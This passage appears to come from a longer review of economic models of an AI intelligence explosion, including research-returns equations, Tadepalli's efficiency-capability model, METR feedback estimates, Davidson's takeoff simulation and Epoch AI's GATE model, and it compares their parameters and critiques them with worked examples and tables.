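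Davidson and Houlden try to account for gains in intelligence by converting them into an equivalent increase in the number of copies. If a more capable model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as a doubling of software. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, doubts that more copies can always substitute for a more capable model. If they could, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

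Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work one unit of compute does on them. The tasks depend on each other, so neglecting some holds back the rest. Their elasticity of substitution is 0.61. The model holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed.

Neither efficiency nor capability alone can sustain an explosion in this model. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited efficiency raises research output to no more than about six times what the human staff could produce alone, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. If the chips can supply only as much work as the human staff, output can at most double, however many tasks AI learns to do.

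An explosion therefore has to meet two conditions:

- **Efficiency:** λη/β > 1
- **Capability:** λμ/((1 − ε)β) > 1

When the technology improves by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. The elasticity is ε. If η is 1, the efficiency condition becomes the familiar λ > β. The slower of the two kinds of progress, efficiency or automation, determines the long-run pace, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other.

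Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and the capability returns at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The capability estimate combines METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete with an assumption about how common very long tasks are in research. With inputs drawn at random, an explosion occurs in 49 percent of runs, and efficiency returns are the weaker of the two in 80 percent. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest, so within this model, better data on efficiency would do the most to settle whether an explosion occurs.

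The 49 percent is close to the 58 percent that follows from Davidson and Houlden's range for r, but the agreement is weak support for either number. Both models start from Jones's equation and have a central estimate slightly above 1 with a wide range around it, which almost guarantees a result near one half. "Explosion" is also a strong word for the central case, because with returns of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research, after allowing for duplicated effort, would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5 percent.

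Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs automated researchers, so a shortage of chips for training or experiments could stop an explosion even if both conditions held.

### Which claims survive

Of the five kinds of claim, these models best support claims about what is possible. A fixed stock of chips doesn't rule out accelerating progress, even if feedback takes time or people always do some of the research. The directional claim that fewer chips mean slower research also holds in each model, but none gives a reliable estimate of how much slower.

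The threshold claim holds only for a given version of the equation, because each version has its own threshold. A measured λ/β of 1.2 would be enough for an explosion in the original equation, but if labor accounts for half of research input, the relevant ratio is 0.6 and progress slows down. In Tadepalli's model, the answer also depends on how fast AI learns to do new tasks, which λ and β don't measure.

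A forecast also requires a precise estimate of the exponent. At the starting pace used above, the singularity is 7.2 years away if the exponent is 1.2 and 29 years away if it is 1.05. Davidson and Houlden's median inputs imply an exponent of 1.05, and lowering λ in those inputs from 0.6 to 0.5 would remove the explosion altogether.

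## Can the parameters that decide takeoff be measured?

Records of past research can show the ratio λ/β without showing either λ or β. Suppose that over some period research effort doubles four times, while algorithmic efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate and doubles five times. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, the extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 4, and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 4. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, both factors are 16, so they also cancel. Both pairs fit the record perfectly, as does every other pair with a ratio of 1.25.

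Once AI does all the research, the exponent is 1.1 for the first pair and 1.2 for the second. With the same starting pace as in the earlier examples, the singularity comes after 14.4 years for the first pair and 7.2 years for the second. Anyone who accepts the equation can conclude from the record that progress would accelerate, but not how soon the singularity would come.

An abrupt change in research effort would make it possible to tell the pairs apart. If a company suddenly doubled its effort, the growth rate would rise by 41 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second. But Cunningham and colleagues describe past algorithmic progress as smooth and steady, which helps in estimating the ratio but makes it harder to estimate its two parts separately. Tadepalli avoids the problem by stating the conditions for an explosion as ratios and doesn't try to predict a date.

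### Estimates of the returns ratio

When growth is steady, the returns ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) calculated it for computer chess. Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) did so for language models and computer vision in an essay for Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Eth and Davidson gave a range for software research in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Tadepalli compares the results:

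| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Several fields | – | 1–4 |

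Four of the six ranges include values on both sides of 1. Ho and Whitfill's range for language models, the field closest to the research that AI companies would automate, lies entirely above 1. The estimates for chess and vision are relevant only under the bridging premise that returns in those fields resemble returns in language modeling.

The ratio also depends on what counts as a research input. Tadepalli counts only staff, whose numbers have grown about 2.4-fold a year at leading companies. But researchers also use chips, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. By one estimate, salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff make up a third of research input and chips the rest, inputs have grown almost threefold a year, and Tadepalli's ratio falls from 1.07 to 0.85. The ratio also combines different periods, because Tadepalli measures staff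 growth largely since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Most of the disagreement comes from the other half of the ratio, efficiency growth. The table below uses estimates that Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues collected. The last column uses 2.4-fold annual growth in research inputs for every row, so only the efficiency estimate varies.

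| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied returns ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining gains that are the same at every scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |
| Training for image classification | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| The whole training process (2025 estimate) | 3.5-fold | 1.46 |
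| The whole training process (2026 estimate) | 10-fold | 2.68 |

Some of these numbers differ because they measure different things. For example, an estimate of pretraining progress alone leaves out the improvements companies have made to later stages of training. The estimate from running costs is closest to the parameter in Tadepalli's model, because the same chips can run more automated researchers when each one uses less compute. However, it comes from a small set of models, and its 90 percent interval is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

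The two estimates for the whole training process differ almost threefold. Researchers usually calculate efficiency gains as the part of the improvement in capability that added compute doesn't explain, so if they misjudge compute, they also misjudge algorithmic progress. For example, a new model's capability might match a 12-fold increase in effective compute. If physical compute grew fourfold, algorithms improved threefold, but if it only doubled, they improved sixfold. Companies have published little about their training compute since 2024, which makes recent estimates especially uncertain.

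The lowest estimate comes from the experiments on older methods in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The paper accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 comes from changes that help more at larger scales. The remaining factor, about 2.6 over eleven years, is the gain a developer would get at any scale.

Cunningham and colleagues show why this matters for an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. The standard assumption is that capability depends on A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms always help. They contrast this with an extreme case in which capability is T times the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to a million does nothing until the company gets more chips.

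They also offer the reply that developers may have discovered algorithms that need large scale because their compute was growing and they had little reason to look for any other kind. A company with a fixed stock of chips might search for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. We can't tell from the historical record how well this would work, because compute and algorithms advanced together throughout it.

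### Can compute replace researchers?

If the number of automated researchers grows while the stock of chips stays fixed, progress depends on how well their work can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They reason that a company chooses its mix of the two partly by price, so if compute becomes cheaper relative to wages and the company switches heavily to compute, the two are good substitutes.

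The paper fits two versions of the formula for combining inputs to the data. In the baseline version, compute and researchers are substitutes. In the version that accounts for how large the leading models have become, they are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

An invented example shows how the same data can give both answers. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. Compute per researcher changed by the square of the price change, so the elasticity is 2. But suppose researchers learn only from experiments as large as the leading models, which now take 100 times as much compute to train. Each experiment then needs 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 10 times as much relative to wages. Each researcher still runs the same number of useful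 experiments as before, so the elasticity is 0.

The choice between the two versions therefore depends on whether small experiments are informative about large models. The evidence that many algorithmic gains depend on scale suggests that researchers would miss some important ideas if they tested only on small models. But it doesn't show that every useful experiment has to be as large as the leading models, which is what the second calculation assumes. The method also assumes that companies chose their mix of inputs sensibly while staff and compute were both growing fast. It gives only indirect evidence about a company whose research workforce grows 900-fold while its stock of chips stays the same.

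### What experiments could show

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill call for experiments. In the most direct one that Cunningham and colleagues propose, an AI company would randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, but the company could save money by giving teams extra AI labor instead of extra people. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, though their answers would be judgments rather than measurements.

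Such an experiment could also separate λ from β. If doubling both inputs made progress 52 percent faster, λ would be 0.6. With a returns ratio of 1.2 from historical data, β would then be 0.5. (Part of λ reflects duplicated work between teams, which an experiment inside one team would miss.)

Measuring the elasticity would be harder. The table below gives the speed of progress relative to the starting point when only the number of researchers rises. It assumes that λ is 0.6 and that researchers and compute have equal weight in the formula.

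| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the researchers | 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 4.0 |
| Perfect substitutes | 1.28 | 10.5 |

If the company doubled its researchers, it would have to measure research progress to within a few percent to tell these cases apart, but with 100 times as many, the difference would be easy to detect. No company can hire that many people for an experiment, but it could run 100 times as many AI agents. The result would apply to AI agents, the workers that matter in a takeoff.

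Cunningham and colleagues describe a small, related experiment that METR has already run. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress mostly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. People had much steadier returns, spending roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents' results came from a single run on one narrow task, so they are weak evidence about AI research in general.

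### The return to better AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), models how better AI, as distinct from more copies of it, speeds up research in any field. He is not the Charles Jones who wrote the research equation. In his model, progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how much a slow task holds back the rest.

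He finds that when AI gets 1 percent better at the tasks it already does, research speeds up by 1 percent times machines' share of research spending. If that share is 30 percent, research speeds up by 0.3 percent. This is useful because a company can find the share in its accounts.

If research tasks are hard to substitute for each other, AI's share of the research budget falls as AI gets better. Suppose AI can do half the tasks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and AI starts out as cost-effective as people. Half the budget then goes to AI, so a 1 percent improvement in AI speeds up research by 0.5 percent. Once AI is 100 times as cost-effective as people, only 9 percent of the budget goes to AI, and another 1 percent improvement speeds up research by only 0.09 percent. Research is by then 3.3 times as fast as at the start, and further improvement at the same tasks cannot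 make it more than 4 times as fast.

A small share of spending can therefore mean that AI does little of the research or that it does its part very cheaply. In either case, getting better at the same tasks adds little. But the share doesn't measure the effect of AI learning new tasks, which raises the limit on research speed, as in Tadepalli's model.

### Splitting the feedback into three effects

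Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback from better algorithms to faster research into three effects that researchers can try to measure separately. Progress in AI sustains its own acceleration, without more people or chips, if the product of the three is greater than 1:

(returns to research) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

The first effect is the familiar λ/β. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

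They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI tests into one score. They estimate the third effect from data on how scores rise with training compute. Their estimate is 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score.

That leaves the second effect, which they have almost no evidence about, so they calculate how large it would have to be. Each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that rate would roughly double research effort, just enough to double efficiency again.

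For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which are 16 points apart. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. That is about 9 percent a point, well below the threshold. Cunningham's team concludes that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger.

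The conclusion depends heavily on the first effect. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls from 15 percent to 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent is enough. If algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to 42 percent.

The 9 percent is also very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. Total research effort also rises by a smaller percentage than researchers' productivity, because experiments still need chips.

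But 9 percent is an average. Suppose productivity rose to 1.5 times its starting level over the first 12 points, then to four times its starting level over the last 4. The gain would be about 3 percent per point at first and 28 percent per point at the end, which is far above the threshold. METR later measured an acceleration at Anthropic, which makes this possibility harder to dismiss.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the second effect from spending, much as Jones does. They multiply the share of the research budget that goes to running AI by a number for how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies. Older estimates put this number between 0.15 and 0.3. If it is 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, while at 0.15 even the whole budget would not be enough. No company has published its share,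 though OpenAI reported that the part of its research compute used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. Like Jones's spending share, this method leaves out the gain from AI learning new tasks.

Even a correct estimate could soon be out of date. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress may be very fast for a while, but even if that process eventually needs no compute, the total compute required only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, say in METR's note that there isn't overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They describe the calibration as "very loose", which fits because one disputed input can reverse the result.

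### Two arguments that the feedback is too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, argued in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation implies a much smaller gap, since 15 percent is less than twice 9 percent.

Different assumptions about researchers' productivity can explain a difference that large. If researchers' work makes up a third of research input, a fourfold gain in their productivity adds about 3 percent to research effort per ECI point, and a twofold gain adds about 1.4 percent. The loop would then have to be about 5 times stronger with the fourfold gain, or 11 times stronger with the twofold gain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, these factors fall to about 2.5 and 5. Naam's range is therefore reasonable for cautious inputs, but other published inputs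 give a much smaller gap.

Naam also points to OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86 percent of the time. The longest tasks they completed 80 percent of the time took people about 15 minutes, and that length did not increase noticeably over the first seven months of 2026. Based on test results, he would have expected about four hours.

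He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable. The records are good evidence that AI research still needs people, but they don't measure how much research speeds up when models improve. OpenAI's staff may also have given better models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents speeds up work on many problems but does much less to make harder problems solvable. If this is right, λ may be lower for copies of an AI system than for people, who differ in their training and ideas. Suppose λ is 0.6 for human researchers and β is 0.5, so historical data give a returns ratio of 1.2. If λ is only 0.4 for copies, the ratio falls to 0.8 once they take over the research, and progress slows. The historical estimates above can't test this, because people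 did most of the research in the years they cover. Naam says there are fewer experiments with large groups of agents than he would like.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas start from research spending and find that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit has cost more than the last. They also estimate a model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

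An explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find, depending on how quickly the research effort needed for progress rises. To keep efficiency growing at a constant rate, each doubling takes 2^(β/λ) times as much research effort as the one before. If AI did all the research, progress would accelerate when this multiple is below 2 and slow down when it is above 2. A returns ratio (λ/β) of 1.5 gives a multiple of 1.59, so progress would accelerate, while a ratio of 0.8 gives a multiple of 2.4, so progress would slow down.

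We can't yet tell from research budgets which side of that line AI is on. Spending has to be adjusted for prices before it can measure research effort, and in AI research the price of compute falls quickly while wages don't. Cunningham and colleagues know of no price index that fits this mix of compute and labor, and they ask companies to publish one along with their total research spending.

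## What do large economic simulations add?

Ord's equation and similar equations start with a company whose AI already does the research, and they take its chips and budget as given. Large simulations model who pays for the chips and when AI learns each task, since it will probably learn some long before others. This lets them give dates, growth rates and sums of money that a single equation can't, but each of those results depends on many more assumptions.

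### Davidson's compute-centric model

In Davidson's 2023 simulation, companies spend on chips and on research into better hardware and software, which increases effective compute. Each time the largest training run passes a new size threshold, AI can do more of the economy's tasks, including research tasks. This raises output and speeds up research, so effective compute grows faster and the cycle repeats. Once AI can do 6 percent of cognitive tasks, investors "wake up" and spend much more.

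Under Davidson's best guesses, AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks by about 2036 and all of them by about 2040. He assumes that full automation takes a training run of 10^36 operations with current algorithms, and that 20 percent automation takes a ten-thousandth of that, or 10^32.

Users can change these two numbers, and the program then calculates how much compute every other level of automation takes. A critic who read the code found that making the hardest tasks harder can make early automation easier. If the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much compute as Davidson thought, while 20 percent automation still takes 10^32 operations, the program cuts the compute needed for 5 percent automation by a factor of about 12. The simulated investors then recognize AI's potential two and a half years sooner. When the critic rewrote the formula so that the early requirements depended only on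 the 20 percent level, the effect disappeared. Varying the parameters one at a time might never have revealed the problem, because it lies in a formula that connects them.

More broadly, the critic complains that bridging premises are missing. One of Davidson's headline lessons is that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation arrives earlier. This follows in the model. If 20 percent automation gets easier and full automation stays as hard, the gap between them widens, but investment and AI assistance also arrive sooner and bring forward the date of full automation.

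Davidson gets this result by changing one parameter and holding the rest fixed. In the real world, whatever slows takeoff might change the other parameters too. For example, if companies struggle to fit AI into their work, takeoff will be slower, but AI will also help less with research, and full automation may come later. The lesson holds outside the model only if the causes of a slow takeoff are largely independent of the causes of late automation. The critic points out that Davidson never argues that they are independent.

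### From money to effective compute

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) presents a later simulation that uses several of Davidson's ideas and models the economy more fully. Anyone can run the simulation on a website.

Its first module converts spending into effective compute. A dollar spent on chips buys a certain number of operations per year, and better algorithms accomplish more with each operation. Hardware and software both improve according to Jones's research equation, with money as the research input and β written as φ. Better software increases the effective compute of all existing chips, but companies must buy new chips to benefit from better hardware.

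The module also includes several factors that slow growth. Software progress slows as it approaches a ceiling. If the ceiling is 10,000 times the starting efficiency, software that has reached 100 times the starting efficiency improves at half the speed it otherwise would. Expanding chip production quickly is also expensive. At the default settings, adding half the world's stock of chips in one year costs 3.75 times as much as the same chips would at ordinary prices, and doubling the stock in a year costs 10 times as much.

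GATE can't settle whether software alone could cause an intelligence explosion, because its research input is money. In Ord's version of the equation, better software immediately adds researchers. In GATE, better software must first raise the world's output, and then somebody has to spend part of the increase on research. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, acknowledge that the model rules out a software intelligence explosion as people usually describe it. In the model, software could improve by several factors of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000 percent.

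### From compute to output

The second module determines which tasks AI can do, starting with 10 percent of them. With the default settings, this share begins to rise when a training run reaches about 10^30.5 effective operations, and each further tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points until AI can do all tasks at 10^36.5. Letting AI work longer on each problem can make up for a training run that is up to about 300 times too small.

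AI also needs compute to do the work. In the model, the number of "digital workers" on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person, which ranges from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks to 10^24 for the hardest. The world starts with about 10^28 operations a year for running AI, enough for 10 trillion digital workers on the easiest tasks but only 10,000 on the hardest, even if AI could already do them.

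The third module combines all the tasks into one quantity of labor, using the substitution formula introduced earlier with ρ = −0.65, an elasticity of about 0.61. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks and supplies unlimited labor for them, while people do the other half as before. The combined quantity of labor then rises to at most 2.9 times its original level, since (½)^(1/−0.65) is 2.9. Output can at most double if the stock of buildings and machines stays the same, but it can rise to 2.9 times its original level once that stock has grown by the same factor.

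By default, however, workers who lose their tasks to AI move to the remaining tasks. If AI does half the tasks, twice as many people work on each of the others, and the limit doubles to 5.8.

| Share of tasks AI does | Limit if displaced workers stop working | Limit if they move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 2.9 times | 5.8 times |
| 70% | 6.4 times | 21 times |
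| 90% | 35 times | 345 times |

The drag from slow-moving tasks, which economists call a Baumol effect, limits how large the economy can get, not how fast it grows on the way there. Skeptics often cite this effect as a reason why AI can't cause explosive growth, but the growth rate depends on how quickly the economy reaches the limit. If AI did 30 percent of tasks and the economy took five years to reach its limit of 2.5 times its starting size, it would grow by about 20 percent a year. If it took 25 years, it would grow by less than 4 percent a year.

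The limit also disappears once AI can do every task, which the modelers assume will eventually happen. A stronger bottleneck therefore reduces growth only until then. Potlogea and Ho report that a large acceleration usually occurs even with much stronger bottlenecks.

### Who decides how much to invest

How quickly the economy approaches these limits depends on investment. In the simulation, a single planner for the world economy, rather than companies and investors, decides each year how much output to consume and how much to invest in chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner also divides compute between training AI and running it. It aims to maximize the well-being of a typical household over all future years, with each year's well-being counting about 5 percent less than the previous year's. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how much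 compute each task will take to automate.

A computer solves the planner's problem by starting with a guess for every decision over a long period, typically 160 years, then gradually adjusting them until it can find no further improvement.

Because the simulation uses a planner, the modelers don't have to guess how AI companies will compete, but they also can't use it to produce prices, wages or interest rates. *GATE* acknowledges that these would have helped to test the model, because market data on them is constantly available and they respond to what investors expect.

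### Measured, borrowed and judged numbers

| Part of the model | Parameter | Default | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations per dollar per year | 10^18 | Measured: speed and price of the H100 chip |
| Compute | Chips lost each year | 30% | Measured: failures in one supercomputer, 2012–2019 |
| Compute | Effect of software research spending (λ) | 0.14 | Borrowed: a chess program, with an adjustment |
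| Compute | How steeply costs rise when chip production expands | 4 | Judged |
| Compute | Ceiling on software efficiency | 10^4 or 10^5 | Judged; the paper gives both values |
| Automation | Training compute to automate every task | 10^36.5 | Borrowed: Cotra's Biological Anchors |
| Automation | Share of tasks automated at the start | 10% | Calibrated to the share of world output spent on computing |
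| Automation | Distance from first new tasks to full automation | About 6 factors of ten | Judged |
| Production | Substitution between tasks (ρ) | −0.65 | Borrowed: studies of the whole economy |
| Investment | Yearly discount on future well-being | 5% | Borrowed: economic policy studies |

The measured numbers mostly describe today's chips, while those that determine when automation happens and how far software can improve are taken from other work or set by judgment. The plausible range for the compute needed to automate every task runs from 10^33 to 10^41. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that range alone would move the date of full automation by eight years.

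Borrowed numbers can be just as uncertain, because using each one requires assuming that it applies in the new setting. The modelers take ρ from estimates of how easily the economy substitutes between capital and labor, and apply it to substitution between tasks. Those estimates run from 0.45 to 0.87. If AI does half the tasks and displaced workers stop working, the limit on the combined quantity of labor is 1.8 times at the low end and about 100 times at the high end. The default of 2.9 times is therefore one value from a very wide range, even if the estimates do apply to tasks.

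Converting labor to money also lowers the apparent returns to software research. The modelers start with a returns ratio (λ/φ) of 1.25 from earlier studies, which would be high enough for an explosion in Ord's version of the equation. They assume that λ is 0.4 for research labor, which makes φ 0.32. Then they multiply λ, but not φ, by 0.35, because extra money buys less than a proportional increase in research labor. The ratio in the simulation is therefore 0.14/0.32, or 0.44. To keep software improving at a steady rate, the planner has to increase research spending 2.3 times as fast as software improves.

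This is reasonable while money mostly buys the time of scarce human researchers, but it may be too pessimistic once AI does the research. *GATE* describes lowering λ as a way to get more conservative results for users who expect human researchers to remain a bottleneck. So two modelers could accept the same study of past research but choose numbers on opposite sides of 1.

### Results that the modelers don't believe

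With the default settings, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, who presented the results for Epoch AI in June 2025, called this "extremely unlikely". The planner's optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion. That is almost a quarter of world output, and more than 100 times the roughly $200 billion that the modelers estimated companies were spending on compute.

The modelers had built three optional add-ons to make the results less extreme:

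- The "R&D wedge" makes the planner underestimate the benefits of research. It represents companies that invest less because others will share in the gains from their discoveries.
- Investor uncertainty makes the planner unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do. In one test, the planner thought there was a 50 percent chance that automation would stop at 30 percent.
- Labor frictions prevent workers who lose their tasks to AI from moving to other tasks.

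With all three switched on, the world economy still grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and by more than 30 percent a year around the time AI can do everything. With only the first two, investment in 2025 falls from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, still about 80 times the estimate of actual spending.

The add-ons could delay an acceleration, but they had little chance of preventing one. In the uncertainty add-on, the planner may fear that automation will stop at 30 percent, but the modelers assume that it continues to 100 percent. Once AI passes 30 percent, the planner learns that the fear was unfounded and invests accordingly. Testing whether growth would still explode if automation stopped for good would require changing how far automation goes in the model, not only what the planner believes.

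Potlogea and Ho hesitated to add more brakes because at some point they would be forcing the model to give the answer they wanted. That worry is sensible, but it also applies to the brakes already in the model. If they reject its growth figure for 2027 because it conflicts with what they know about the world, readers can reject its figures for later years for the same reason. The failure would be more informative if it showed which part of the model was wrong. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why actual investment is so much lower than in the model, including future regulation, taxes, the cost of robots and investors' conformism, but they say they can't identify the main one.

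The gap in investment also affects the growth results. Potlogea and Ho were surprised that growth could exceed 20 percent a year when AI had automated only 30 percent of tasks. But the earlier calculation showed that 30 percent automation can mean growth of either 20 percent a year or less than 4 percent, depending on how quickly the economy adapts. A planner who invests 100 times as much as real companies do will produce the faster growth.

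Potlogea and Ho think the simulations should still change people's minds somewhat. They say they built the model for qualitative insights, not precise predictions, and that it still showed acceleration when many of the skeptics' objections were taken into account. They also note that critics attack the model from both sides. Some say it leaves out robotics, market power and the slow spread of technology, while others say it leaves out recursive self-improvement and AI's effect on research outside the AI industry. They conclude that nobody should be nearly certain either way, and they find highly confident skeptics especially hard to understand.

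Criticism from both sides doesn't show that the model's errors cancel out, because the missing forces may differ greatly in strength. A stronger reason to take the model seriously is that skeptics now have to say which premise they reject. Someone who gave explosive growth less than a 1 percent chance *because of Baumol effects* has a reason to reconsider, since slow tasks don't stop the acceleration if AI eventually learns them all and investment is fast. But the model provides no evidence about whether AI will learn them all or whether anyone will invest that much.

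Epoch AI also published comments from a reviewer who spent about three hours on the paper and found the model far too conservative. The reviewer liked how it modeled money from automation paying for new chip factories. But even its 95th-percentile scenario, which should be one of its most extreme, was much less aggressive than what the reviewer considered most likely. The reviewer thought the model made a fatal mistake by effectively ignoring superhuman AI.

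The production formula supports this complaint. It calculates how much of a task gets done by adding the number of digital workers to the number of human workers. The result is Ord's "labour explosion" applied to the whole economy, in which AI can supply any number of workers for the tasks it has learned, but none of them contributes more than a person would.

The reviewer also noted that the model doesn't set aside compute for research experiments, and asked which of its many details affect the results. For example, would leaving out the extra compute for running AI change them? *GATE* suggests such analyses as future work. Until someone does them, users can't tell whether a surprising result comes from the economics or from an incidental detail.

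### Linked research sectors

Better software can speed up research directly, as in Ord's equation, or by making the economy richer, as in GATE. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include both effects in one model with several research sectors. The model has a technological feedback loop, in which progress and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. They prove that growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The analogous condition for a single sector is a returns ratio above 1.

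Links between sectors can produce explosive growth, as an invented example with two sectors shows. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software is enough to sustain a further 0.7 percent in software and 0.4 percent in hardware, and a 1 percent improvement in hardware sustains a further 0.7 percent in hardware and 0.4 percent in software. Neither sector would explode on its own, because 0.7 is less than 1, but the two together would, because each 1 percent improvement sustains further improvements totaling 1.1 percent.

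If software improves by 1 percent, its own feedback adds 0.7 percent, then 0.49 percent and so on, for a total of 3.3 percent. This improves hardware by 1.3 percent, which hardware's own feedback raises to 4.4 percent. The better hardware then improves software by another 1.8 percent. Progress accelerates because this is more than the 1 percent that started the loop.

A returns ratio below 1 for software alone, like the 0.83 estimated for computer chess, therefore rules out an explosion only if software gets no help from other sectors. The estimates in the previous section may matter less than they seemed to, and we would also need to measure how much chip design speeds up when software improves, and how much software research speeds up when chips improve.

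Besides this theorem, Davidson and colleagues report a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Estimating the timing requires much more information than the theorem does. In the two-sector example, suppose both technologies start out doubling every year and β is 0.5 in both sectors.

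| Effect of each sector on the other | A 1 percent gain comes back as | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4% | Never |
| 0.31 | 1.1% | After 289 years |
| 0.4 | 1.8% | After 29 years |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | After 14 years |
| 0.7 | 5.4% | After 7 years |

The last four rows all meet the condition for an explosion, but the time until the singularity ranges from 7 years to almost three centuries. A singularity within six years therefore requires either links well above the threshold or very fast progress at the start. If the links were half as strong as the simulation assumes, the theorem would still hold, but the singularity might come decades later or never.

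The date also depends on how well researchers can work in parallel, which is the subject of Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. We can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from past research, so a lower λ implies a lower β too. Halving both numbers in the two-sector example leaves the middle column of the table unchanged but doubles every date in the last column.

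Delays are a more serious problem for the six-year figure. Li and colleagues showed that, in a single sector, any fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research removes the singularity. The same must be true when every loop has a delay. Links through hardware are particularly slow, because a new chip factory takes roughly two years to build, according to the data behind GATE. If each round needed a new factory, only three rounds would fit in six years. Progress could still be very fast, particularly if most of it came from software, but the six-year figure is best read as the time when these equations stop being usable.

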